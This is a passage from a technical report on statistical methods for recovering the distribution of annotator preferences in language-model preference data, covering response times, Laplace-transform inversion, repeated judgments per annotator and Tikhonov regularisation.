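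Choices between two pieces of text are harder to time than choices between two sums of money, because much of the recorded time will be spent reading, which varies with the length of the responses and the annotator's reading speed. The basic method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but careful people probably wait for more evidence. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, and note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

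Their method targets the average, but under the same model, choices and times together determine the whole distribution. Let h(t) be the density of decision times for indifferent people. Across the population, the density is

h(t) E[cosh(Bv) e^(−v²t/2)].

Once B is known, dividing by h(t) leaves a Laplace transform, which determines the distribution of |v|. The choices then show how many people with each |v| prefer each response. Repeating this for every direction of x gives f, by the Cramér–Wold theorem. This result is derived from the model and relies heavily on the model being exactly right.

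### Why a penalty is still necessary

None of these additions makes the inverse problem well-posed. Inverting a Laplace transform is severely ill-posed, so small errors in the distribution of response times can produce large errors in f. For three-way choices and ties, the choice probabilities are logistic curves shifted sideways by log 2 or k. Shifting a curve doesn't change how much it blurs each wave, so only 0.15% of a wave with frequency 3 survives, as before. The even part becomes visible, but it is as blurred as the odd part.

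A second answer from the same annotator recovers some of the lost information. In the report's first example of ill-posedness, telling apart two populations in which everyone likes length took about 80,000 single answers at a 200-word gap. If each annotator answers twice, we can tell the populations apart by how often people contradict themselves, which takes about 4,700 annotators, or 9,400 answers. Both figures apply only to choosing between two known candidates.

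Many linked answers per person could help much more. Suppose only the weight on length varies, and the developer chooses pairs with a 100-word gap and an accuracy difference that makes each annotator nearly indifferent. After m answers, the error in each annotator's estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 2/√m, compared with 1.8 for the logistic noise in a single answer. The surviving fraction of the wave with frequency 3 would rise to about 39% with 19 answers, the median in PRISM, and 76% with 67, the median in Community Alignment. If ten weights vary and the information is split equally among them, 67 answers would preserve only about 7%.

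Real conversations are less informative than these ideal pairs, and Chen and colleagues' estimates of individual weights in PRISM were mostly noise.

The grid version of Tikhonov regularisation can use linked answers with a small change. For each annotator and type, the developer adds the product σ(x'βᵣ)σ(y'βᵣ) as a predictor of whether the annotator picks the first response both times, and leaves the penalty unchanged. If the possible types are −b, 0 and b, the data are exact and α approaches zero, the method now returns the correct shares of 40%, 0% and 60% for the 60–40 population, whatever the reference.

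With a finite sample, the penalty is still needed to limit noise. Even on this three-point grid, it takes about 8,000 people, each judging a pair with x'b = 1.5 twice, to estimate the total share of annotators who care in either direction to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. A finer grid needs more people or a stronger penalty.
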